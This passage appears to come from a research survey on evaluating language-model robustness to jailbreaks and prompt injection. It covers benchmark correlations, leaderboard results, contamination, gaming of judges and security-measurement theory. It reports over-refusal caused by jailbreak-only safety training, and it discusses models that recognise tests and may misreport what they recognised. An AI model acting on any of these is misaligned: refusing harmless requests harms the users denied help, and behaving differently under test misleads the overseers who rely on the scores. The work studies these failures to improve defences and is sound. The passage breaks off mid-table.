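Ren and colleagues were worried that developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, which they called safetywashing. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated that score with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Their results for tests called "adversarial" fall into two groups:

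| Test | What it contains | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Statements that people wrote to fool a model | 0.815 |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos, paraphrases and similar changes | 0.655 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar tasks with stronger changes | 0.458 |
| GCG | Jailbreak strings from a search program | −0.284 |
| Human jailbreaks | Templates that people shared online | −0.314 |
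| TAP | Jailbreaks that a language model wrote and refined | −0.428 |

The Adversarial NLI dataset (ANLI) has no attacker in the security sense, and by 2024 it was almost indistinguishable from a capability benchmark. Among image classifiers, scores on naturally difficult photographs also correlated strongly with ordinary accuracy (0.979), while resistance to deliberate pixel changes correlated negatively with it (−0.418).

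The negative figures mean that the more capable chat models of 2024 resisted jailbreaks somewhat less well. Some of the weaker models may have failed to follow the jailbreak because they were not capable enough. The models included Llama 2 and Llama 3, and developers have since put much more work into safeguards, so the direction of the relation may no longer hold.

Desai and colleagues studied the question again in 2026 with 53 models. Model rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often resembled rankings on capability benchmarks more than they resembled one another. Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks did not follow this pattern. Their rankings were strongly opposed to each other, because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

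For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers also fitted two statistical models to individual answers, one with a single shared trait and one with a separate trait for each benchmark, and compared how well they predicted held-back answers. Separate traits helped most for refusal paired with over-refusal, raising a standard measure of predictive accuracy (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect) by 0.062. The increase among capability benchmarks was only 0.012.

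A low correlation between a capability benchmark and a jailbreak benchmark may partly reflect different scoring methods. Most capability benchmarks check answers against a key, while many jailbreak benchmarks use a language-model judge. In Desai and colleagues' data, whether a language model did the judging was a better predictor of which benchmarks agreed than the concept they were supposed to measure.

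### Capable models and secure agents

Later results for agents weakly suggest the opposite trend to the 2024 jailbreak figures. Bazinska and colleagues tested 34 models on b3 in late 2025 and found that more capable models were generally more secure. They measured capability with an agent-task index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. More capable models may be better at telling their user's instructions from text that merely looks like instructions.

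The two most capable models, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, were large exceptions, ranking 8th and 14th for security. Another was Claude Haiku 4.5, the most secure model although it is the smallest in its family. Size made no clear difference to security when models answered without reasoning first. With reasoning turned on, larger models were modestly more secure, mainly because the very smallest did badly.

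Turning on reasoning made most models more secure. The exceptions were two of the smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, which became more vulnerable. Reports of a model's security score therefore need to include the reasoning setting.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, provide a partial replication. They analysed the competition against 13 models that CAISI also reported on, and compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models were hijacked somewhat less often, but it was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.74 to 0.29, which is compatible with both the b3 result and no relation.

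Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the rate fell from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the model's family and training matter more than its raw capability, and they note that *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a study of an earlier competition with 22 models, reached a similar conclusion.

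Haiku was the least secure Claude model in this competition, but a Haiku model came first on b3. The two tests used different scenarios and mostly different reasoning settings, and the competition required attackers to hide the attack from the user. Such differences in test design can affect the ranking of even three closely related models.

Safeguards differ just as much among leading chatbots. Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four developers' flagship models in July 2026 for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They assembled 1,000 random combinations of 67 jailbreak techniques and looked for "universal" combinations, which worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

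| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 combinations chosen by experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

All four were their developers' leading models, so capability is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Timm and colleagues say developers could close many of the gaps with publicly described defences that competitors already use, such as separate filters on the model's inputs and outputs. These attacks did not adapt to the model's replies, so the zeros don't rule out success by a stronger attacker.

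A newer model is not always safer. Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. But in the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

Whether capability seems to affect robustness can also depend on the strength of the attack. *aiXamine* (2026) tested several models against two sets of fixed attacks and against PAIR, in which an attacking model revises its prompt after each failure. On one fixed set, Claude 4.5 scored 99.5 out of 100 and Gemini 3 scored 94.9. Against PAIR, Claude scored 96 and Gemini scored 20. With only the fixed attacks, the two models would have looked almost equally robust.

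The same test showed no benefit from size within Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, where models from 9 billion to 122 billion parameters all scored between 98.7 and 99.5. But differences are hard to detect when scores are this close to the maximum, so stronger attacks might still reveal one.

### Robustness is probably several traits

The two-trait model represents robustness as a single trait, which is doubtful. Ordinary ability is close to a single trait. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten capability benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation among 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, and that three factors fitted much better. One of the three was strictness in refusing, and another was almost unrelated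 to that strictness.

The same problem appears within a single benchmark. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) favored describing HarmBench results with three traits rather than a single score. The three groups of items differed in what they asked the model to do, rather than in the kind of harm involved.

Which agent looks safest can depend on the benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results from several agent-safety benchmarks for models released in 2024 and 2025. InjecAgent tests resistance to planted instructions, while AgentHarm tests how much of a harmful task a model completes for its user. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm (0.89 out of 1) but second from the bottom on InjecAgent (0.32). GPT-4.1 nano was the best on InjecAgent (0.94) but scored only 0.42 on AgentHarm.

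An agent's AgentHarm score improves with every step it fails to complete, whether it refused or got stuck. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model with a low science score, so it may have looked safe on AgentHarm partly because it couldn't finish the harmful tasks.

Tests of similar threats agreed more closely. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for the models' knowledge, AgentHarm results still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to a set of jailbreak prompts. This suggests that both tests measure a tendency to comply with harmful requests, which knowledge tests miss. But the estimate comes from only 19 models, and its 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

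Correlations between benchmark scores can easily mislead when only a few models are tested. With seven models, Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and a test of recognising safe behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

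### Attack rates and everyday traffic

A sample of real traffic answers a different question, because most users are not attacking anything. Let $q$ be the share of requests that contain an attack, $r_a$ the failure rate on those requests, and $r_o$ the failure rate on all the others. The failure rate across all traffic is

$$r = q\,r_a + (1-q)\,r_o.$$

Suppose an email assistant handles a million messages a day, one in 10,000 contains an attack, and 8.5% of attacks succeed. The assistant then receives 100 attacks a day, of which eight or nine succeed. Successful attacks make up only 0.00085% of its traffic, so a reviewer who read 10,000 random messages would have about an 8% chance of seeing even one.

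For the same reason, an attack success rate is a poor estimate of how often users will have a bad experience. The MLCommons rate for plain requests is also a poor estimate, because the designers did not choose those requests at random.

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed shows how much the choice of attacks alone can change the attack success rate. They took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded at least once and reran them on every model that could process them. These attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 8.5% and 0.5% across all attempts in the competition. Gemini had been the most vulnerable model in the competition, but two others were more vulnerable to the selected attacks.

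Neither set of attacks resembles normal traffic. The contestants competed for prize money, could see the conversation before writing their attack, and knew which action they had to trigger. To estimate the harm to real users, a developer would have to combine a realistic attack success rate with an estimate of the share $q$. This share can change overnight if someone posts a working attack online, so traffic from a month with few attacks may be a poor guide to the next month.

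## How publication and reuse weaken an attack benchmark

A capability test loses value when its questions leak, because models can memorise the answers. Its designers can replace the leaked questions with new ones of the same kind, since a subject such as school mathematics stays the same from year to year. An attack benchmark also becomes outdated as attackers invent new methods, even if its attacks are kept private. If its designers publish the attacks, anyone can use them.

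*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) shows the decline in old attacks. It tested several sets of attacks on the same models, mostly with the same 200 harmful goals. An older collection of "Do Anything Now" templates, which tell a model to drop its rules, succeeded 27.4% of the time, compared with 53.1% for attacks drawn at random from a newly generated pool. The newer methods may always have been stronger, so age may not explain the whole difference.

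Training a model against published attacks is legitimate in itself, because learning to refuse a known jailbreak makes the model safer against that jailbreak, whereas memorising the answer to a mathematics question makes it no better at mathematics. But once a model has been trained against an attack, its score on that attack is poor evidence about other attacks.

### Training on released prompts

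In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) looked for signs of such training in ten guard models, which screen prompts before a chatbot sees them. Young compared their accuracy on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

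Some of these gaps are misleading because the two sets have different proportions of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones, so a guard that lets nearly everything through scores higher on the public set. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B has a reported gap of 26 points, but the published totals imply that it caught similar shares of the harmful prompts in both sets, about 22% of the public ones and between 19% and 27% of the new ones. Qwen3Guard's gap is real, because it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones.

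Even so, Young acknowledges that this doesn't prove anyone trained on the public prompts. The new prompts hide their purpose in business or research language, and some are so mild that a guard could reasonably allow them. *GuardNet* (2026) gives a second suggestive case, a detector with a perfect score on a test set that overlaps with public data. The score could come from memorisation or from an easy test.

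A better test would use new attacks that match the old ones in category, style and difficulty, and would include models that developers trained before the benchmark came out. Suppose those earlier models fail on 20% of the old attacks and 25% of the new ones, while a later model fails on 5% of the old and 25% of the new. The failure rate is five points higher on the new attacks for the earlier models and 20 points higher for the later one. The extra 15 points suggest that the later model learned the published attacks.

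Repetitive items make this kind of learning easier. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that more than 45% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, were near-duplicates. A model that has learned to refuse one prompt will probably refuse its near-duplicates too.

### Tuning to a released judge

A developer can also prepare for the benchmark's judge instead of its attacks. The simplest way, which McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, is to build the judge into the product and block every answer it flags. If the judge is consistent, it will then find no violations.

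Suppose 20% of a model's answers are violations and the benchmark's judge catches 84% of them. If a filter uses the same judge to block answers, the measured violation rate is zero, but about 3% of the model's answers are still violations that reach users. The filter also blocks every acceptable answer that the judge wrongly flags, and the safety score doesn't count these errors. This example is hypothetical and isn't evidence that developers use such a filter. A developer could also exploit the judge less obviously by training a model on its verdicts, so that the model learns to produce whatever the judge accepts.

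To detect either version, testers can have people or a second, secret judge score the same answers. Disagreement alone doesn't show tuning, because judges can disagree widely without it. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in languages with little training data on three open-weight models. Keyword matching gave an average success rate of 96.0%, while a language-model judge gave 2.7%. A better sign of tuning is a new model that improves on its predecessor according to the public judge but not the secret one.

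### Refusing whatever looks like an attack

A model can also get a good score by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, such as a long role-play with elaborate rules. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured the extent of this behavior in two small Llama models.

They collected 64 responses from each model to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts. They then trained the model on the prompts that worked most often, without being certain to work, and paired each with one of the model's own safe responses. A second version of the training alternated these prompts with harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. The table gives results on separate test prompts:

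| Model | Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless jailbreak lookalikes refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None added | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Jailbreaks only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Jailbreaks and lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None added | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Jailbreaks only | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
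| Llama 3.2 3B | Jailbreaks and lookalikes | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |

After the jailbreak-only training, the 3B model refused more than half of plain harmless requests. A benchmark with only harmful prompts would not measure this, so the training would look like a great success. The same amount of training on ordinary harmless prompts raised refusals of the lookalikes by only 10 points in the larger model and 3 in the smaller one, so the jailbreak prompts caused most of the change.

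These are small, old models, and larger ones may better distinguish harmless role-play from harmful role-play. The test jailbreaks also came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the low success rates may not hold for other kinds of attack.

The control described earlier, a harmless request in an attacker's disguise, tests for this problem. How much it matters that a model refuses such requests depends on the disguise. Maple and colleagues suggest that refusing prompts with known jailbreak features may do society little harm. That seems right for a request wrapped in three layers of code, but many people use role-play for fiction or language practice.

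### Recognising a test

A model that recognises a benchmark may respond differently than it would to a real attacker. It might be more careful, in which case its score would overstate its safety, or it might treat the harm as fictional and be less careful. Publishing the benchmark makes it easier to recognise, because a later model's training data may include both the prompts and papers that describe them as tests.

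Attack benchmarks provide indirect evidence that models can distinguish tests from real attacks. Golchin and Wetter found that refusals on AdvBench and HarmBench depend heavily on openly sinister wording that real attackers would rarely use. A model could use this wording to recognize a test, but it could also refuse simply because the words are sinister.

To separate these explanations, testers could keep the attack the same and change only the cues that suggest a test. For the email assistant, they could plant the same instruction in an inbox full of placeholder names and in a copy of a real office inbox, used with permission. If the assistant resisted the instruction only in the placeholder inbox, its score would be a poor guide to real use. Testers could also ask the model whether it is in a test, but it may misreport what it recognised, or recognise a test without acting on it.

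### What three benchmarks release

Benchmark designers disagree about how much to publish. JailbreakBench, released in 2024, requires researchers who submit an attack to publish its prompts, so that others can reproduce the result. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark and b3 keep some or all of their attacks private.

| | JailbreakBench | b3 | MLCommons v1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Public | Weaker ones public, strongest 210 private | Taxonomy public; prompts, code and names of the attacks private |
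| Scoring | Public | Public code | Rubric, rules and measured error rates public; the judge's models and instructions private |
| Outside checks | Anyone can repeat a test | Anyone can run the code with the weaker attacks | Authorised reviewers can see the records |

Both b3 and MLCommons cite misuse as well as overfitting as concerns. Bazinska and colleagues argue that their attacks are hard to reuse because each was written for a particular scenario. They also offered the affected developers a chance to patch their models before the release. Patching protects users, but a later model's good score on the public attacks may then only show that the patch worked. Nobody can patch every copy of an open-weight model, so criminals can still use an old attack long after it has stopped being useful in a benchmark.

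Maple and colleagues treat publication as irreversible and judge each release by the worst harm it could realistically cause. They consider, for example, whether the content has any lawful use and whether attackers are held back mainly by a lack of information or by a lack of materials. For indiscriminate weapons, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all systems.

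Child-safety experts advised MLCommons that each system's results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons plans to publish these results once it can attach margins of error that include the judge's mistakes. For now it publishes only each system's overall grade and Resilience Gap, not its results by hazard, so a buyer can't find out which of the eight systems is worst at refusing requests about weapons.

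### Checking a secret benchmark

Anyone who doubts a JailbreakBench result can rerun the test and look for mislabelled prompts. MLCommons reserves its prompts, answers, human labels and scoring records for authorised auditors and researchers, so everyone else has to rely on them to check a result. So far, the review has included one member organisation's examination of the attack implementations. A reviewer with no stake in the results would be more convincing, especially since one of the benchmark's authors works at Google DeepMind and two of the eight systems are Google's.

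Partial publication already allows some checks. Readers can see the mismatch described earlier between the MLCommons judge's error rates and the benchmark's results only because MLCommons published both.

An auditor can check a random sample of the prompts instead of reading them all. If a sample of 60 contains no faulty prompts, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the whole set are faulty. Outsiders could test the benchmark without seeing it by submitting a model with a planted weakness and checking whether its score fell. The organisers could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt file before testing. This would not reveal the prompts, but an auditor could later use it to confirm that nobody had changed them.

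A public benchmark seems better for research on new attacks and defences, where others need to repeat and extend the work. For a buyer choosing a system, a secret test with independent audits is probably better, because developers have a commercial reason to prepare for a public one.

### How BenchRisk scores longevity

McGregor and colleagues built BenchRisk to rate how much people can rely on a benchmark when making decisions. It lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 measures that reduce the risk. One of its five scores, longevity, covers problems that develop over time, such as developers training on the test.

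Each problem has a severity $s$ between 0 and 1, and BenchRisk assumes at first that it will certainly happen. If measure $i$ cuts the likelihood by a share $l_i$ and the severity by a share $m_i$, the benchmark earns

$$s - s\prod_i (1-l_i)(1-m_i)$$

points. For example, letting developers run a benchmark an unlimited number of times has a severity of 0.8. Restricting tests on demand cuts the likelihood by 70%, so it earns $0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.56$ points. BenchRisk adds up the points for all the longevity problems and rescales the total to run from 0 to 100.

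Of the 26 benchmarks that the researchers scored, AILuminate had the highest longevity score, 75. The private version of ARC-AGI, a puzzle test of how efficiently systems learn new skills, came second with 52, while the public version scored 9. No other benchmark scored above 28, and 20 of the 26 scored 11 or less.

These scores measure precautions, not how long a benchmark lasts. The researchers compared longevity scores with how quickly models had improved on seven benchmarks. Models had improved most slowly on private ARC-AGI, but the researchers considered seven benchmarks too few to draw conclusions. They also relied on what each benchmark's makers said about their own practices. Some of the researchers worked on AILuminate and began the list of problems while building it and its predecessor, so the list may suit AILuminate better than other benchmarks. Most of the 26 benchmarks are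 not attack benchmarks, and the 26 include neither b3 nor the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark.

ARC-AGI also shows that keeping a test secret has limits. Competitors never saw the private puzzles, but they received about 10,000 scores over four years, and the test's designers suspect this was enough for competitors to overfit to the puzzles. Every score reveals a little about the hidden items. Suppose a developer submits 50 versions of a model to a test with 264 attacks, and every version has a true failure rate of 20%. By chance alone, the best of the 50 would have a measured failure rate of about 14.5% on average. Organisers therefore need to limit the number of submissions as well as hide the prompts.

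### Held-out sets, regenerated attacks and new versions

A held-out set is the part of a benchmark that developers never see. AILuminate has a public practice set and a private official set, and a system that does much better on the practice set may have been trained on it. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark keeps its disguised prompts secret, but their plain versions come from the practice set. A developer who trained on the practice set could therefore reduce a system's failure rate on plain requests from 10% to 2%, say, without affecting its 20% failure rate under attack. The Resilience Gap, which is the difference between the two rates, would rise from 10 to 18 points, and the system would look more fragile although it had become no easier to attack. MLCommons plans to use the official set in future versions.

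Regeneration replaces old attacks with new ones from the same procedure. Zhang and colleagues rewrote their 200 harmful goals using eight published attack methods, tested the results on four small development models, and kept the prompts that worked on the most models. The single-turn prompts selected this way succeeded 81.8% of the time on other models but covered only 77.5% of the goals. Choosing the best prompts for each goal in turn covered all 200 goals but lowered the success rate to 73.3%. It also raised the share of model pairs with clear differences from 71% to 84%.

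Designers can easily rerun this procedure whenever the prompts leak. But developers can run the same public methods on the same goals and train on the output, so new prompts protect better against memorisation than against training on the methods. When MLCommons announced its taxonomy, it set a goal of producing attack code that others could use to check and regenerate the prompts. Such code would also help developers prepare for the benchmark.

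Designers need to give the benchmark a new version number whenever they replace the attacks, because scores on the old and new attacks aren't comparable. Suppose model A fails on 20% of attacks in version 1, and a year later model B fails on 24% in version 2. If A fails on 30% in version 2, then B is the safer model on the new attacks, even though its failure rate is higher than A's was in version 1. A new judge can also make scores incomparable, as the difference between 96.0% and 2.7% for the same kind of attack shows.

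To compare scores across two versions of a benchmark, designers can run several of the same systems on both. They can also save the old answers and have the new judge score them, which separates the effect of the judge from the effect of the attacks. This will matter for version 1.1 of the MLCommons benchmark, which is due to have new seed prompts, more attacks and a redesigned judge. The eight systems in the current version all have open weights, so MLCommons can run them again even if their developers stop offering them.

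## What each kind of benchmark can assure

Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim about a system, under stated conditions. An email assistant that handles ordinary requests almost perfectly may still be easy to attack, and resisting every attack in a benchmark does not rule out frequent mistakes on ordinary requests. A developer who wants to claim both reliability and security therefore needs separate evidence for each.

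### Why reliability does not imply security

The case for testing attacks separately has three premises:

1. A representative sample of requests shows how often a system fails, provided that people keep using it in the same way.
2. An attacker chooses inputs because they make the system fail, and can repeat the ones that work.
3. The rarity of those inputs in ordinary use does not limit how often an attacker can send them.

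The conclusion is that a low failure rate in ordinary use puts no upper bound on an attacker's success rate.

Sampling works well for estimating failure rates in ordinary use. Suppose the developer of the email assistant draws 3,000 requests independently from its traffic and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^{3000}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising this kind of bound in 1983.

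Suppose one ordinary prompt in 10 million makes the assistant forward a private message. A sample of 100,000 prompts would miss this failure about 99% of the time, since $(1-10^{-7})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.99$. If the assistant handles a million requests a day, ordinary users trigger the failure about once every ten days. An attacker who finds one of these prompts can send it 1,000 times in a day. If it works every time, daily failures rise ten-thousandfold, although the model has not changed.

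Rarity protects the assistant from someone who searches blindly, since they would need 10 million attempts on average. But attackers can instead learn from failed attempts, as they did in Security Arena.

A large enough sample of real traffic would include attacks, but only past ones. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) argues that security never has the fixed pattern of use on which reliability estimates depend. Attackers abandon methods that fail, learn about the system, and invent methods that nobody had imagined. Littlewood and colleagues concede that ordinary use also produces inputs nobody foresaw, so the contrast between attacks and ordinary use may look less sharp to the system's owner.

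### What a clean attack result shows

A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, if the judge scored the result correctly. If no attack succeeds, the result shows only that these attacks failed with this access and budget. Bertolino and Strigini state more generally, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, that no software test short of an exhaustive one can prove the absence of faults.

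Exhaustive testing is impossible for a language model and unrealistic even for simpler systems. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) examine attacks that an attacker develops on a stand-in model and then uses against an image classifier. They argue that full coverage is infeasible because there are too many possible stand-ins and attacks. They recommend testing with some stand-ins that resemble the target and some that don't, which broadens the evidence but still leaves cases untested.

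A clean result should be more reassuring the more often an unsafe system would fail the test. Kaur compares a riskier system with a safer one that fails half as often. The table converts some of Kaur's results into odds, which show how far each outcome of a 520-prompt test (the size of AdvBench) should shift a reader's belief about which system they have.

| Failure rates of the two systems | No failures in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
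|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the safer system | 6.8 to 1 for the safer system |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the safer system | 1.5 to 1 for the riskier system |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 1.003 to 1 for the safer system | 2 to 1 for the riskier system |

If the riskier system fails on 1% of prompts, it would fail about five times on average in a test of 500 prompts, so a result with no failures is good evidence that the tested system is the safer one. If it fails on only 0.001%, both systems would almost always finish the test without failing, so a clean result is almost no evidence either way. A bigger test helps, but if the riskier system fails less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 prompts, even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot double the odds that the tested system is the safer one.

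Kaur concludes that a clean result can outweigh a single failure when harm is common. This is slightly misleading, because both outcomes favour the safer system in the top row of the table, where one failure is fewer than either system would usually produce.

These calculations treat every prompt as an independent draw with a fixed failure rate, so they apply to attacks like those in the benchmark, not to an attacker who invents something else. One confirmed failure shows that somebody can make the system fail, but a clean result is very weak evidence that nobody can. A failure needs confirming because the judge may be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags one acceptable answer in ten, a single flag raises the odds of a real weakness by at most a factor of ten.

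A skilled attacker can make a clean result much more informative. In one of Kaur's examples, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. It would take about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence on a test where unsafe systems fail 0.1% of the time and safe ones 0.05%. But if the campaign would also succeed against 90% of safe systems, its failure is no evidence of safety. The numbers are invented, but it seems right that testers need to know how their attackers perform against acceptably safe systems, which attack success rates alone don't show.

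### Where a sample of ordinary use is better

Many of an email assistant's worst mistakes may involve no attacker, such as sending a salary letter to the wrong colleague because two people share a first name. A threat-based benchmark would not include this case. A random sample of use finds such failures roughly in proportion to how often users encounter them, so the developer can fix the most common ones first. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) warn in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* that tests designed to find faults can waste effort on failures that almost never occur in operation.

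A usage sample is also the right way to measure needless refusals. In FORTRESS, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 21.8% of the harmless prompts, but all of those prompts were on topics close to weapons, terrorism or crime. If one in 200 harmless requests from real users is on such a topic, these refusals affect only about 0.1% of harmless requests. Measuring the actual share requires a sample of real usage.

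Developers need the same kind of base rate to judge an alarm. Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and one message in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million messages, the filter flags 95 attacks and about 10,000 harmless messages, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. An attack benchmark can supply the 95%, but the false alarm rate and the share of messages that are attacks depend on what ordinary users send.

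### Lessons from software testing

Software engineers have long debated whether to test a program as its users will use it or to look for its faults. Frankl and colleagues call these operational testing and debug testing, and compare them by how reliable the program is after its developers fix every fault the tests find.

In one worked example, a program fails on 1.5% of inputs. One large fault causes failures on 1% of inputs, and each of five small faults causes failures on 0.1%. To reach the target failure rate of 1% or less, the developers must remove either the large fault or all five small ones. They have six tests. A debug tester aims one test at each fault, with only a 1% chance of finding the large one.

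| How the developers use six tests | Chance of finding any fault | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs drawn from ordinary use | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Debug tests certain to find every small fault | 100% | 100% |
| Debug tests with a 70% chance of finding each small fault | 99.8% | 17.6% |
| Debug tests with a 50% chance of finding each small fault | 96.9% | 4.1% |
| Debug tests certain to find four small faults, with a 1% chance for the fifth | 100% | 2.0% |

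Debug testing is much better at finding faults, but it can be worse at reaching a target reliability if its tests are even slightly less than perfectly targeted. Frankl and colleagues conclude that debug testing cannot demonstrate a program's achieved reliability. The same applies to attack testing. A red team that finds 40 jailbreaks has helped the developer, but that count does not measure how often the repaired system will fail.

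The example is not a reason to give up attack testing, because it measures a fault's importance by how often ordinary inputs trigger it, and an attacker can trigger a fault every time even if ordinary inputs rarely do. Frankl and colleagues also leave out the consequences of failure, though a rare fault that leaks passwords matters more than a common one that misspells names.

Operational testing also becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. Running one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies until one failed would still take 114 years. Fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough, because each remaining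 fault is rarer and takes longer to find.

Language models are easier to test in this respect because a developer can run many copies at once and doesn't have to wait for a flight to end. To show that fewer than one ordinary request in 10 million causes a failure, the developer would need about 30 million independent requests without a failure. Generating that many answers may be possible, but somebody must also judge them. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.1% of acceptable answers would raise 30,000 false alarms. Butler and Finelli similarly note that checking a program's answer often takes longer than producing it.

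Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the limit another way. If a system has run for a time $t_0$ without failure, and the observer started with no view about its reliability, the chance that it will run for a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

An assistant that has worked for 90 days therefore has only an even chance of working for another 90. Predicting further ahead requires strong evidence from other sources, and a developer's good record with earlier products adds less than one might hope. If its last eight models were all safe, the same kind of calculation gives the ninth a 90% chance of being safe, provided it resembles the others.

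Not all the assumptions behind these results hold for AI systems:

| Assumption | Does it hold for an AI system? |
|---|---|
| The same input always gives the same result | Often not, so testers have to estimate a probability of failure for each input |
| Use during the test resembles later use | Roughly, for ordinary users over a short period, but not for attackers |
| Tests are independent of one another | Not if they are variants of one attack or repeats of one prompt |
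| A repair removes a fault and adds no new ones | Doubtful, since retraining can change a model's answers to unrelated requests |
| Testers can recognise a failure | Only as well as the judge can |

### Measuring security by effort

Reliability engineers often measure how long a system runs before it fails. Littlewood and colleagues argue that time rarely suits security, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. They propose measuring effort instead, which includes the attacker's time, money, experience and ability. If $E$ is the effort that the next breach requires, then

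$$R(e) = \Pr(E > e)$$

is the chance that the system withstands an effort of $e$.

An attack benchmark with a fixed budget estimates one point on this curve. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts give three points. The number of attempts is a crude measure of effort, since one attempt might take a second and another a week, but the curve is still much more useful than any single point.

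Adding up the efforts of different attackers is harder. In the simplest model, breaches occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per unit of effort, so attackers who spend $e_1, \ldots, e_n$ all fail with probability

$$\exp\left(-\lambda \sum_i e_i\right).$$

Under this approach, a thousand people who each spend one hour would be exactly as dangerous as one person who spends a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues call the approach naive, partly because attackers learn from their own failures and from one another.

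Littlewood and colleagues also note that some weaknesses allow many further breaches with little effort, as happens when someone posts a jailbreak online. A failed attack can be valuable too, because someone who has ruled out half of the possible passwords has information worth selling. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) followed up these ideas in *Towards operational measures of computer security* with two experiments on measuring attackers' effort and reward.

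### A claim with every condition filled in

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends explicit claims about software, since no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. For an attack benchmark, an explicit claim could take this form:

*On [date], attackers with [access] and [budget] attempted [threat class] against [system and version]. Judged by [success criterion], they succeeded at [rate].*

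The table completes the claim for a hypothetical email assistant and for the jailbreak benchmark by Maple and colleagues.

| Part of the claim | Hypothetical email assistant | MLCommons jailbreak benchmark v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version 3.2, with its input filter on | Eight open-weight models |
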